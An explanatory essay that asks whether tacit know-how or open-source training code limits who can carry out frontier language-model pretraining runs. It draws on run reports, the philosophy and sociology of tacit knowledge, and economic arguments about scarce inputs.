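# Tacit know-how in large AI training runs: is skill or open code the limit?

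## What a large training run involves and what open code supplies

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Most of what it can do comes from pretraining, a single long computation in which the network processes trillions of words on thousands of processors for weeks or months. Anyone can download software for this for free, including Megatron-LM from NVIDIA, DeepSpeed from Microsoft, MaxText from Google and TorchTitan from the PyTorch developers at Meta. Developers have used some of these packages to train models with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers. Yet only a few organisations carry out frontier runs, which are at or near the largest scale attempted at the time.

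The price of processors explains part of this gap, and perhaps nearly all of it. The other possible explanation is know-how, the practical ability to plan, run and rescue a training run, whether or not anyone has written it down. Weighing the two requires knowing in some detail what happens during a run and how much of the work the free software does.

### Tokens, updates and the cost of a run

Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model, Trinity Large, with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. In English text, its tokens average just under five characters. At each step of training, the model takes in a batch of text and, at each position, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The loss is the average error of these predictions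 (the cross-entropy), and lower is better. The software then computes the gradient, which gives the direction to change each parameter, or adjustable number in the network, to reduce the loss. An update rule called the optimizer moves the parameters accordingly, by an amount that depends on the learning rate. Too low a rate wastes computation, and too high a rate can make the loss rise and never recover.

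*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that Meta trained OPT-175B with batches of 2 million tokens. The plan was to raise the learning rate from zero over the first 2,000 steps, then lower it to a tenth of its peak over 300 billion tokens. Batches have since grown much larger, reaching 134 million tokens per step for Trinity Large. The software also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and the optimizer's internal state from which the run can resume.

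The usual measure of a run's size is compute, the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). With N parameters and D training tokens, a simple rule gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The rule appears in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) still treats it as the common approximation. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards from the error to the gradients takes twice as many, for a total of six. The podcast host Dwarkesh explains in *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* that the backward step takes twice as many because each matrix multiplication has two inputs and the software has to compute gradients for both.

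Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The example has the same dimensions as Apertus-70B, which Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025, *Apertus*) trained in Switzerland on up to 4,096 GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI training. We can estimate its training time from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *TorchTitan* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that training that model, also on 15 trillion tokens, took 30.84 million GPU-hours on 16,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. By the 6ND rule, this required about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so each chip averaged roughly 330 trillion useful operations per second. At that rate, one H100 would need about 600 years to train the 70-billion-parameter example, and 4,096 would need about 54 days if nothing went wrong.

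The rule omits the computation needed to compare each token with the earlier ones in its context, which grows with the length of the text. For a network of Apertus-70B's shape, this adds about 4% at a context of 4,096 tokens and about 60% at 65,536. In a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks ("experts"), N has to be the number of parameters active for each token. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but activates 13 billion for each token, so training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, around a fifth of the Apertus figure.

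Training is spread over many processors both to save time and because a large model doesn't fit in one processor's memory. Seventy billion parameters at 16 bits each fill 140 gigabytes. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two more numbers per parameter, which take another 560 gigabytes at 32 bits each, and gradients and intermediate results need further space. NVIDIA's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes. This rules out the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, in which each GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The standard first remedy is fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), in which each GPU stores a slice of every layer and fetches the rest just before using it. Adding GPUs shrinks the computation each one does per step, but the time for exchanging data stays about the same, so in a large enough cluster the GPUs are idle while data arrives. Engineers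 then also split single matrix multiplications across GPUs (tensor parallelism) or place successive layers on different GPUs (pipeline parallelism). Liang and colleagues find that FSDP alone is often sufficient up to about 512 GPUs, and they recommend combining all three methods beyond roughly 4,200.

### From first experiments to final checkpoint

A team can usually afford the full run only once, so it begins with small ones. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested their architecture and optimizer on models of 1 and 3 billion parameters and measured efficiency gains of 30–40%. The Trinity developers trained two complete smaller models, of 6 and 26 billion parameters, as part of what they call a scaling ladder. The small models served to check the data pipeline, the training recipe and the infrastructure before the large one depended on them. This stage also helps a team rule out ideas. Sirovatka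 and colleagues tried an alternative tokenizer that encoded English in 29% fewer tokens, but they could not reproduce any corresponding improvement in the model and kept the ordinary design.

Meanwhile, the team prepares the data. It collects text, filters it, removes duplicates, converts it to tokens and sets the data mixture, the proportions in which web pages, code, mathematics and other sources enter training. The Apertus team removed pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawlers, even from crawls made before the opt-out. The OPT team discarded parts of the Pile, a public collection of texts, partly because they made the gradients jump in trials with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. In early Trinity runs, a pattern for splitting long strings of digits took minutes on single documents, and the developers had to rewrite it.

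Success at small scale does not guarantee a successful launch. The first attempts at Trinity Large became unstable in the router, the component that sends tokens to experts. The standard method for keeping the experts evenly busy had worked for the two smaller models. It corrects each expert's load by a fixed amount at every step, and the developers suspected that with many experts these corrections would keep oscillating. Among other fixes, they switched to a rule whose corrections shrink as the balance improves, and the final run finished without a loss spike (a sudden rise in the loss).

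Once a run is stable, the team monitors it for weeks or months. Training OPT-175B used 992 GPUs for about two months, and hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts. Each time, the team paused the run, tested the machines, removed the suspect ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. When the loss diverged, they went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower learning rate. Much of this has become more automatic since 2022, but the Apertus report still has whole sections on system fixes, container crashes and restart strategies. Some interventions during a run are planned, as when the Trinity developers enlarged the batch and switched data mixtures partway through.

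The last part of pretraining is annealing. The learning rate falls towards zero, and teams often save their best data for this phase. Apertus also had a phase of training on longer texts, which extended its context to 65,536 tokens. The final checkpoint is the base model, which developers then turn into a chatbot or an agent.

### What the frameworks contain

Megatron-LM is the oldest of the four packages and the one the Apertus team built on. NVIDIA's *Megatron-LM and Megatron Core* combines a library of building blocks with ready-made training scripts. The library supports all the forms of parallelism above, another for distributing experts, and arithmetic at precisions down to 4 bits. NVIDIA also publishes tuned configurations for well-known mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3. *Megatron Core* also helps operate the cluster, with automatic restart, detection of faults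 and hangs, and fast checkpointing.

DeepSpeed is best known for ZeRO, a close relative of FSDP that saves memory by removing duplicate copies of data across GPUs. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes its three stages: the first divides the optimizer's state among the GPUs, the second also divides the gradients, and the third also divides the parameters. DeepSpeed lists the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG and the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM among the models trained with it. A later addition lets a team resume from a DeepSpeed checkpoint with the model divided differently, which helps when the number of working machines changes.

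A third family is built on JAX, Google's library for numerical computing. MaxText runs on GPUs and on Google's own TPU chips, and since April 2026 it has included configurations for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.2 and the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2. Its documentation covers emergency checkpoints, diagnosing hangs and measuring goodput, the share of paid cluster time that advances the run. Programs in this family can save their state with the Orbax library. Gaffney, Li and colleagues (2026), who describe Orbax, regard asynchronous saving, which lets training continue during a save, as crucial to efficiency. According to Zhou (2026), Apple's AXLearn runs on GPUs, TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, while MaxText does not support Trainium and Megatron-LM supports only GPUs.

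PyTorch's TorchTitan is the most compact of these codebases. It supports fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) and tensor, pipeline and context parallelism (the last divides long texts among GPUs), and it includes configurations for Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Its asynchronous checkpointing cut the overhead of saving the 8-billion-parameter model by a factor of 5 to 15. Its Flight Recorder logs every exchange between GPUs, so if a run hangs, an engineer can see which GPU failed to take part.

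### What they leave to the user

The published tests of these packages mostly measure speed. NVIDIA trained a 462-billion-parameter model on 6,144 H100s at good efficiency, but "without training to convergence". Liang and colleagues used at most 512 GPUs and measured throughput at the 90th step. They also checked separately that the loss falls as it should. But high throughput at step 90 on 512 GPUs is weak evidence of how a run on 16,000 GPUs would go in its third month.

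The open restart and logging tools cover part of the work of diagnosing cluster failures. A log can show which processor stopped responding, but someone still has to find out whether the cause was a bad chip, a cable or a bug in the team's own code, and whether the machine can go back into service.

Open code leaves a larger gap in the settings for a new scale. A sample configuration describes a model that somebody has already trained, so it doesn't cover a different size or design. Even copied settings may need changes during a run. The OPT team took its initial parameter settings from Megatron-LM's script for a 175-billion-parameter model and most of its other settings from the published description of GPT-3, but still had to change the learning rate several times mid-run. The Apertus team had to add its own activation function, loss and optimizer to the Megatron code.

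Open code leaves most of the data work to the user. TorchTitan has one preconfigured dataset, C4, a cleaned web crawl with 144 million entries, and the user has to supply anything else. NVIDIA's *Megatron Core* has modules for blending several datasets, but the user chooses the proportions.

Engineers also have to decide when to stop or rewind a run. Software can restart a job that has crashed, but when the loss is rising and the job is still running, somebody has to judge whether it will recover. From watching their own run, Zhang and colleagues learned to look for checkpoints at which the scaling factor that protects small 16-bit numbers from rounding to zero was still healthy, and after which the signals in the last layer would shrink. Engineers can now learn some of this judgment from handbooks and published logbooks.

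People disagree about what this division of labour implies. Some think skill is the limit. They argue that new kinds of fault keep appearing at each new scale, as someone who discussed failed runs with Dwarkesh believes, and that people with experience of such runs are the ones who catch these faults in time. If they are right, a team with the code and the processors but without those people would waste much of its compute on runs that fail or disappoint.

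The other view is that open code has already made most of the necessary skill available, and Liang and colleagues write that TorchTitan "democratizes" pretraining. If so, frontier groups differ from everyone else mainly in the processors, data and money they have.

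## What tacit knowledge is, and how it differs from secrets and missing documentation

Whether open code can make up for missing skill depends on why the skill is missing. A team may be unable to do part of a run because a competitor keeps the method secret, or because nobody has written it down. In either case a good document would solve the problem. A document helps much less with a skill that people learn only by practising or by working beside someone who already has it. Writers often use "tacit knowledge" for all three, which makes it hard to say whether publishing more would help.

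Tacit knowledge usually means knowledge that a person or group uses but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* takes a similar definition from the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie. Most of the disagreement is about whether such knowledge can be put into words. Codification means turning know-how into text, formulas or software that others can use.

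### Knowing how and knowing that

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". A person can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others without being able to explain how. This is good evidence that people often can't describe their own skills, but weaker evidence that such skills can't be captured in any form. Programs now recognise faces well, and anyone can copy such a program, even though its parameters don't explain in words how to recognise a face.

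Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out his main argument, a regress. Suppose that to act intelligently a person always had to consider some relevant truth first. Considering a truth can also be done well or badly, so doing it well would require considering another truth first, and so on without end, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle added that no list of facts would make a stupid player of a game clever.

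Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued against Gilbert Ryle in 2001 that knowing how to swim is knowing that a certain way of moving is a way to swim. They answer his regress argument by pointing out that people use knowledge without deliberately considering it, as a driver does when braking at a red light. An obvious objection is that a beginner can know the relevant fact and still be unable to swim, for example after an instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully says, "that is a way you could swim". Stanley and Williamson reply that a real swimmer grasps the same fact in a practical way, which the beginner does not. Critics find this notion obscure, or suspect that it brings ability back under another name. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to make the notion more precise by comparing a practical way of grasping a fact to a computer program, which breaks a task down into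 operations that the machine can already execute.

Philosophers have not settled the question, but both sides agree that a true and complete instruction can leave its reader unable to act on it. Pavese's comparison suggests that this happens when the reader cannot already carry out each step, so the same technical report on a training run may be enough for an experienced team and useless to a new one.

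Harry Collins, the sociologist who has done most of the fieldwork on the subject, later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, because they want to keep it to themselves or don't realise what the other person needs to hear. For example, a cook may leave a step out of a recipe because it seems too obvious to mention. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body, as in balancing on a bicycle. Someone can write down the physics of balance, but a rider can't apply the equations quickly enough. Collective tacit knowledge comes from living among the people who share it. Cycling through city traffic, for example, requires a sense of what other road users expect, which differs from place to place.

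Under this scheme, a trade secret counts as tacit knowledge. That is reasonable for a sociologist studying how knowledge spreads, but it would confuse an argument about whether secrecy or a lack of skill holds back new entrants.

### Lasers, sapphire and bombs

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, which worked with gas at atmospheric pressure when nobody else had got much above half that pressure. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members, and later those of the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain.

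Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Apart from the inventors, every laboratory that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or people who moved between them. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the device.

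Some of this was secrecy. A member of the inventors' laboratory told Collins that an article always contained enough to prove success but never enough for a reader to repeat it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. But even open colleagues couldn't pass on what they didn't understand. One important variable was inductance, which limits how fast the current in a wire can change. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains that the successful builders mounted a heavy capacitor on a frame, close to the upper electrode. Someone working from a circuit diagram, which doesn't show the length of wires, would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, and the longer lead kept the laser from working.

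The sources also passed on requirements that turned out to be unnecessary. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One group of learners found this impossible. Another British group filed the electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

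Collins later studied a harder case, partly by watching the experimenters at work. The quality factor, or Q, of a material measures how slowly its vibrations die away. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, recounts that a Moscow group had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire over 20 years, while nobody in the West had got beyond about 50 million. In 1998 members of a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow experimenter whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The Glasgow group then tried 20 ways of suspending one Russian crystal, before learning by email that the crystal was not as good as Checkhov had said. In June 1999, after another week of work with Checkhov, the group measured a Q of more than 100 million. One of its members later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian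 present.

Much of what the Glasgow group had learned was easy to state afterwards. Checkhov hung the crystals on very short threads, and he made his exploratory runs in a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time from two and a half hours. Greasing the thread was harder to explain. The Moscow group had written in their book, available in English since 1985, that a film of fat such as pork fat was important at the points of contact. They gave no amount, and a Glasgow experimenter told Collins that there was "a feel for what's enough and what's too much". The Glasgow group also learned patience. They used to accept a value that stayed the same all morning, but Checkhov would go on making tiny adjustments for days.

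Collins sorted the knowledge that experimenters pass on in this way into five classes, ranging from deliberately concealed tricks to abilities that people exercise without knowing how, such as speaking grammatically. He found no transfer of the last class between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the general language of physics. So even in a celebrated case of tacit knowledge, the learners mostly lacked knowledge that people can point out, demonstrate or eventually explain. Personal contact was not strictly necessary, since an Australian group briefly reported its own replication, using tungsten wire, in July 1999.

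Skill that passes from person to person can also die out. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that this could happen to the design of nuclear weapons. They draw on the history of the first bombs, the spread of weapons to other states and interviews with nearly fifty current or retired members of weapons laboratories. The version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* gives the details. The basic idea of the bomb was clear when Los Alamos opened in 1943, and the first plan for the laboratory had room for only 18 scientists and their assistants. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, because the parts were far harder to make than the physicists had expected.

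By the late 1980s, nuclear weapons designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines, but they still regarded a prediction within 25% of the measured explosive yield as pretty good. They told the interviewers that a new designer took five years to become useful. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design and given up because the subject was "too dynamic". MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if design stopped for long enough, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the weapons rather than simply copy them. But they note that later builders would know that the task was possible and roughly how hard it was, that some of the skills also exist in the civilian nuclear industry, and that a crude weapon might need less skill.

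The laboratories have treated the loss of skill as a danger. Gusterson (2005) describes how, after nuclear testing ended, they tried to train new scientists with simulations and old test data.

These studies are good evidence that the documents available at the time were not enough, but they don't establish that better documents would have failed too. Collins thought the laser was an unusually suitable case for his argument because the field was so new, and Pinch (2013) questions some of his examples and the conclusions he draws from them. The weapons designers were describing how indispensable they were at a time when the end of testing threatened their profession. Five states besides the United States had carried out successful nuclear explosions despite efforts to stop experts from moving between programmes. MacKenzie and Spinardi plausibly answer that even the Soviet and British programmes,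 which set out to copy an American design, had to reinvent much of it, though both succeeded.

### The economists' reply

Cowan, David and Foray (2000) are skeptical of the idea of tacit knowledge. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, they argue that much of what people call tacit is merely not worth writing down. Writing takes up the time of the most skilled people, there may be few readers, and the text may soon be out of date. If writing becomes easier or the number of readers grows, somebody will write the knowledge down.

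Some of the laser's history fits this account. Within a few years of the announcement, a journal article gave scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. Two Canadian firms had also started manufacturing the laser by then, and a customer who buys a finished one needs none of the builder's skill. The fit isn't perfect, because one American laboratory began its work with the article by phoning its authors to check that the tolerances were right.

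The abandoned textbook is harder to classify. Its author had a reason to write it and colleagues who needed it, which is evidence against the economists' view. But "too dynamic" may just mean that the subject changed faster than anyone could revise a book. The obstacle would then be the effort of keeping the book current, which fits their view.

The economists' argument weakens the case for calling AI training know-how tacit just because no public manual exists. A leading company has good reason to explain its methods to new employees but little reason to explain them to outsiders. Outsiders would therefore find no manual whether the methods were impossible to describe or already fully documented on an internal website.

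### Separating five cases

Suppose team A can do something that team B can't, although both have the same code and processors. The most useful way to classify the know-how B lacks is by what B would need to succeed.

| Case | How to recognise it | What team B needs |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Someone at A could write it down today, but A chooses not to release it | The document, or a person willing to tell |
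| Not written down | A would explain it if asked, but nobody has recorded it, perhaps because nobody knows that it matters | The right question, or a comparison of the two set-ups |
| Written, but needs practice | B has an accurate account, fails at first and improves by trying | Repeated attempts, preferably cheap ones |
| Unsayable | A's expert succeeds reliably and tries to explain, but B still fails after practising from the explanation | Time beside the expert, or a tool that does the job in another way |
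| Team routine | No single member of A could do it at B | Several people who have worked together, or time to develop a routine |

The table includes a row on team routines because a group can have an ability that none of its members has alone. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter made this point about companies in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). Weapons design also depended on the group. MacKenzie describes how younger designers took their simulations to experienced colleagues for checking, and how no design went into production without intensive review. A designer who left would have kept a good deal of judgment but lost the colleagues who reviewed their work.

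The cases overlap, and a piece of know-how can move from one to another. At first nobody knew to mention the length of the capacitor's lead, but one sentence is now enough to explain it. A single skill may also have parts of different kinds, so it helps to apply the test to something small and definite, as in the following three invented examples from training.

A company releases a model and discloses that it trained on web pages, code and mathematics, but withholds the proportions and filters. This data recipe is a secret. The proportions are a few numbers in a file and the filters are programs, so the company could send both in a single email. If B received them and could obtain similar text, it could use them the same day.

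Having a recipe is different from being able to produce the next one. A's staff may have chosen the proportions after many small experiments and learned which results to distrust. An email with the proportions would not convey what they learned. B would have to ask how A ran its experiments and then try the method itself before it was clear how much of A's judgment was hard to put into words. Withholding the recipe can therefore make a company look more skilled than it is, and leaking it would not necessarily give a competitor the skill to develop the next one.

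**An undocumented network setting.** The software that carries data between GPUs treats a connection as dead if a reply takes too long. An engineer at A raised this time limit months ago after a series of crashes. The new value is in a start-up script on A's machines, not in the public training code. B runs the same code with the default limit, and its jobs keep crashing.

Nobody has hidden anything, and A's engineer would gladly explain the change. But B doesn't know what to ask, and the engineer may have forgotten the change or never known that it stopped the crashes. The laser lead was a similar case, except that here, if B can get a copy of A's start-up files, it can compare them line by line with its own and find the setting even if no one at A remembers it.

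An experienced engineer may look at a plot of the loss, sense that something is wrong and ask to pause the run before being able to say why. People most readily call this example tacit, but it is also the hardest to classify. The engineer may be reacting to something easy to state, such as a curve that has become slightly too smooth. If a few questions can bring that out, the know-how was unwritten rather than tacit.

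A fair test would be to show the engineer old curves from runs whose outcome is known and see whether the engineer can pick out the bad ones. If not, there is no skill to explain. If so, the next step is to give a colleague the engineer's best written account of how to do it. The colleague may do equally well at once, or only after practising on a few dozen curves. If the colleague still does no better than chance, the skill can't yet be put into words, although a program trained on the engineer's choices might reproduce it. The engineer's unease about a curve might also depend on a colleague's remark that the data changed that morning, in which case the skill belongs partly to the team.

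At least some judgments of this sort can be turned into rules. Zhang and colleagues, who trained OPT-175B, learned during the run which signals to check before choosing a checkpoint to go back to, and then published them. Readers can now apply those checks without having been there. We don't know how many of an expert's hunches could be turned into usable rules, and an engineer's confidence in them is not much of a guide.

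### Where the comparison with laboratory craft is weak

The laser builders and the Glasgow group struggled largely because the variables that mattered, such as the right amount of grease in Glasgow's case, were physical and nobody had recorded them. A training run, by contrast, consists mostly of files. The code, the settings, the order of the data, the loss at every step and even the temperature of each chip can be saved automatically. Copying the files also copies the details whose importance nobody has noticed.

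A large class of tacit knowledge is therefore much less of an obstacle in training than in a laboratory, at least for a team that has the files. Some developers have published training logbooks, but most frontier developers keep theirs private, so few outsiders have the files and the practical barrier is again secrecy. Logs also leave out some of the reasoning. They show that someone lowered the learning rate, but unless the engineer left a note, they don't show which alternatives the team considered or why it rejected them. Even a perfect copy of the files may behave differently on another cluster because of hardware faults, such as loose cables or chips that fail in the heat.

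A bigger difference is that Glasgow wanted to repeat an existing result. A team attempting a frontier run usually wants a larger or better model than any it has logs for, so the logs, like the sample configurations in open code, cover only part of what it needs.

The comparison understates the difficulty of training in one respect. Researchers at Glasgow could fail at 20 suspensions in three weeks and keep trying, and a laser builder who failed lost some time and at most a few thousand pounds. A full-size training run costs so much that very few people have been through more than a handful. Weapons designers had a similar problem, because nuclear tests were too expensive for them to test everything they wanted to. Training teams can practise cheaply on small models, but some problems, like the router instability in Trinity Large, appear only at full scale.

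## What it would mean for know-how to be the scarce input

A team can lack know-how but be limited more by another shortage. Without processors, for example, it can't train a model even if its engineers learn to handle loss spikes. So anyone who claims that skill is the limit has to explain which shortage matters most, and for whom.

Economists compare inputs at the margin, so the scarce input is the one that would improve the result most if the team had a little more of it, given what it already has. Engineers and GPUs have no common unit, so it helps to compare them by cost. If a sponsor offered a team either more processors or help from experienced people at the same cost, the scarce input would be whichever led to the better model.

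An input can be necessary without being scarce. Every run needs electricity, but a data centre with a reliable supply gains nothing from a second power line. A run may also need skilled people, but a team that already has enough of them gains little from hiring more.

The most expensive input isn't necessarily the scarce one. Suppose a company spends $100 million on processors for a run and gets a goodput of 0.55, losing the other 45% of the time to crashes, repairs and repeated work. An engineer who costs $1 million and raises goodput to 0.60 adds 9% to the useful work, as much as another $9 million of processors would. Skill is the scarce input in this run, even though processors take nearly all the money. If goodput were already 0.95, the same engineer could recover at most the remaining 5% of the time.

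### When money can replace skill

A simple formula shows how far extra hardware can make up for a lack of skill:

useful compute = compute × goodput × compute multiplier

The compute multiplier is the factor by which a team's methods raise or lower its effective compute, relative to a stated baseline. A team with a multiplier of 0.5 needs twice as many operations as the baseline team to reach the same loss, perhaps because it chose a poor learning rate or worse data.

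A hypothetical team with a goodput of 0.55 and a multiplier of 0.5 would get 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275 of its nominal compute. The 70-billion-parameter model that 4,096 H100s could train in 54 days under ideal conditions would take this team about 196 days on the same hardware. To finish in 54 days, the team would need 1 / 0.275, or about 3.6 times, as many GPUs, and a rich company might well pay for them.

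In practice the price may be higher, because a larger cluster breaks down more often. Suppose, as a harsh case, that every failure stops the whole run and wastes the same amount of time, and that nothing else wastes any. On the original cluster, the team loses 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82 hours for every useful hour. A cluster k times as large fails k times as often, so its goodput is 1 / (1 + 0.82k). With 3.6 times the processors, goodput falls to about 0.25, and the team gets only 46% of the useful compute it wanted. Even an unlimited number of processors would not raise that share above 61%. Running the original cluster 3.6 times as long would avoid this problem but deliver the model months late.

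More hardware can't fix some faults. If a bug in the data pipeline scrambles part of the text and nobody notices, more processors will only train the same defective model faster. Repeating the run helps when failures are bad luck. If each attempt had an independent one-in-four chance of success, a company would need four runs on average. But a team that can't find the bug will carry it into every attempt. The case for skill as the limit is therefore much stronger if large runs often fail this way than if problems mostly just slow them down.

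### Three imagined teams

A company might buy 16,000 GPUs and hire good programmers, none of whom has worked on a large run. With the same goodput of 0.55 and multiplier of 0.5, it would get about 0.28 of its nominal compute. Know-how would be its scarce input, because if a few experienced people raised both numbers to 0.8, the company would get 0.64 of its nominal compute, 2.3 times as much, without buying any hardware.

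Compute would be the scarce input for ten engineers who had left a frontier developer and could afford 500 GPUs. On a cluster that small, they might reach a goodput of 0.95 and a multiplier of 1. They would have almost no waste left to remove, whereas doubling the number of GPUs would roughly double their useful compute. They may also know how to keep 16,000 GPUs working, but they would have no use for that knowledge yet.

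The case is less clear for a team that trained a frontier model last year and still has the same people and machines. It could train a similar model again without much trouble, so neither input is scarce for that purpose. If it wants to use ten times the compute, it first needs more processors. Once they arrive, its experience may not cover the new scale, and know-how could become the scarce input within weeks.

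Whether skill is scarce depends on the team and the scale of the training run it is attempting. For a shortage of skill to explain why so few organisations train frontier models, many others must already have the processors or be able to get them easily.

### What held back copies of GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020 but didn't release it, so anyone else who wanted such a model had to train one. In 2022 Ben Cottier, a fellow at the think tank Rethink Priorities, investigated what had made this hard. His report, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, covers nine models, including GPT-3. Seven of them met Cottier's definition of a GPT-3-like model, which required at least 10²³ FLOP of training compute. The work took about 500 hours and drew on public documents and on interviews or emails with about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had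 developed large language models.

Cottier concluded that access to compute had been the main obstacle, followed by machine learning and engineering expertise. Data and ideas had not held teams back much, because data cost far less than compute and most of the ideas were public. No team that explicitly set out to copy GPT-3 succeeded for 23 months, until Meta did with OPT-175B.

Part of the evidence for ranking compute first is that it cost about 16 times as much as labour (Rethink Priorities gives a 90% range of 3 to 81). This ratio is weak evidence about scarcity. If labour costs a sixteenth as much as compute, doubling the payroll costs about as much as 6% more compute, and a second group of equally good people might easily be worth more than that. Perhaps teams didn't hire more people because they wouldn't have helped, or because teams couldn't find any with the right experience. Cottier's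 figure covers salaries but not the cost of finding and attracting such people.

Cottier also estimated how far money could substitute for skill. With a total compute budget of about $2 million, copying GPT-3 would have required talent and hardware that only the top three to seven AI developers had. With about $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done it, because they could afford more failed attempts and less efficient training. On these rough numbers, five times the budget made up for most of the gap in skill. But the estimate is for a team with some experience, and it doesn't cover what a team with none would have had to pay.

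The obstacle was different for DeepMind and Google. According to Rethink Priorities, both already had the engineers, data and processors, but had not yet realised how useful such models were or how predictably larger ones improved. A well-equipped organisation can thus decide not to build a model because it doesn't think the model is worth building, and an outsider could mistake that for a lack of skill.

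EleutherAI, a collective of mostly unpaid volunteers, seems to have lost more time waiting for chips than to gaps in its know-how. The cloud company CoreWeave agreed to give it enough GPUs to train a model of GPT-3's size in return for publicity and an open model, but a global chip shortage delayed the work for months. When the cluster was ready, the volunteers needed two weeks to get good results from a type of network they hadn't used before. During the run, they forgot more than once to move old checkpoints off a disk that was filling up, and the run crashed. They finished a 20-billion-parameter model, GPT-NeoX-20B, in January 2022.

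Cottier treats GPT-NeoX as an unsuccessful attempt to copy GPT-3. That is a fair description of the model, but stopping at 20 billion parameters is poor evidence that EleutherAI couldn't have gone further. It had trained large models so that researchers could study them. By the end of 2022 other developers had released larger ones, the biggest of which matched GPT-3 in size, so EleutherAI felt free to turn to studying models itself. It had also lost several of its leaders to other employers. By its own account, it was hard to teach people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then ask them to work for nothing. Money was scarce here too, but EleutherAI needed it to keep skilled people rather than to buy chips.

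The study has other weaknesses, most of which Cottier points out. Many of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of several, and nine cases from one narrow field can't support firm generalisations. Cottier counted OPT-175B as a successful copy because it scored only about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, but later accepted that it was very likely a good deal worse overall. If so, a strong industrial team failed to match GPT-3 even with two more years of published methods and better chips, and expertise or data may have mattered more than the ranking suggests.

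### The argument in four premises

The claim that know-how keeps others from the frontier depends on four premises:

1. Open code leaves out something that a large run needs.
2. A team can't quickly read or buy what is missing.
3. It can add compute, money and data more easily.
4. All of this stays true as the frontier moves.

Open code leaves out settings for new scales, most of the data work and the judgment to stop or rewind a run. When a team copies a design that has already worked, filling these gaps seems to take little extra time or compute. Rethink Priorities estimates that the lack of open training code delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by about two months and Meta's OPT project by about two weeks. Publishing all the settings of a GPT-3-like model would save someone copying it about 8% of the total compute. These estimates also come from a time when developers published most of their methods,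 so they are weak evidence of how much time or compute a team would need to find good settings for a model that nobody has described.

A company that can't get the missing knowledge by reading may still be able to hire people who have it, as OpenAI and Stability AI did with some of EleutherAI's volunteers. This is a serious objection to the second premise, since one well-paid group might bring most of what a newcomer lacks, including routines for working together. But hiring doesn't increase the number of experienced people, so although one company can solve its own shortage this way, ten companies trying at once would mostly bid up salaries.

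The claim that compute is easier to add than know-how looks weakest. EleutherAI had people and a promise of free hardware and still had to wait for chips. By 2024 a cluster of 100,000 H100s cost around $5 billion and needed roughly 150 megawatts, which puts it out of reach for nearly every organisation. The claim is plausible only for the largest technology companies and for states, which can raise such sums and may find it harder to assemble a team. Even they have to wait for chips and power, and could meanwhile train people on smaller runs.

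The fourth premise is that new problems appear at least as fast as people solve the old ones and publish the solutions. The router instability in Trinity Large is some evidence for this, although the model's developers fixed it themselves. A problem that is new at a given scale might defeat inexperienced teams, or it might take any competent team a few weeks to solve. Once someone has published the fix or put it into a software package, the next team doesn't need to work it out.

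### A scarcity that moves with the frontier

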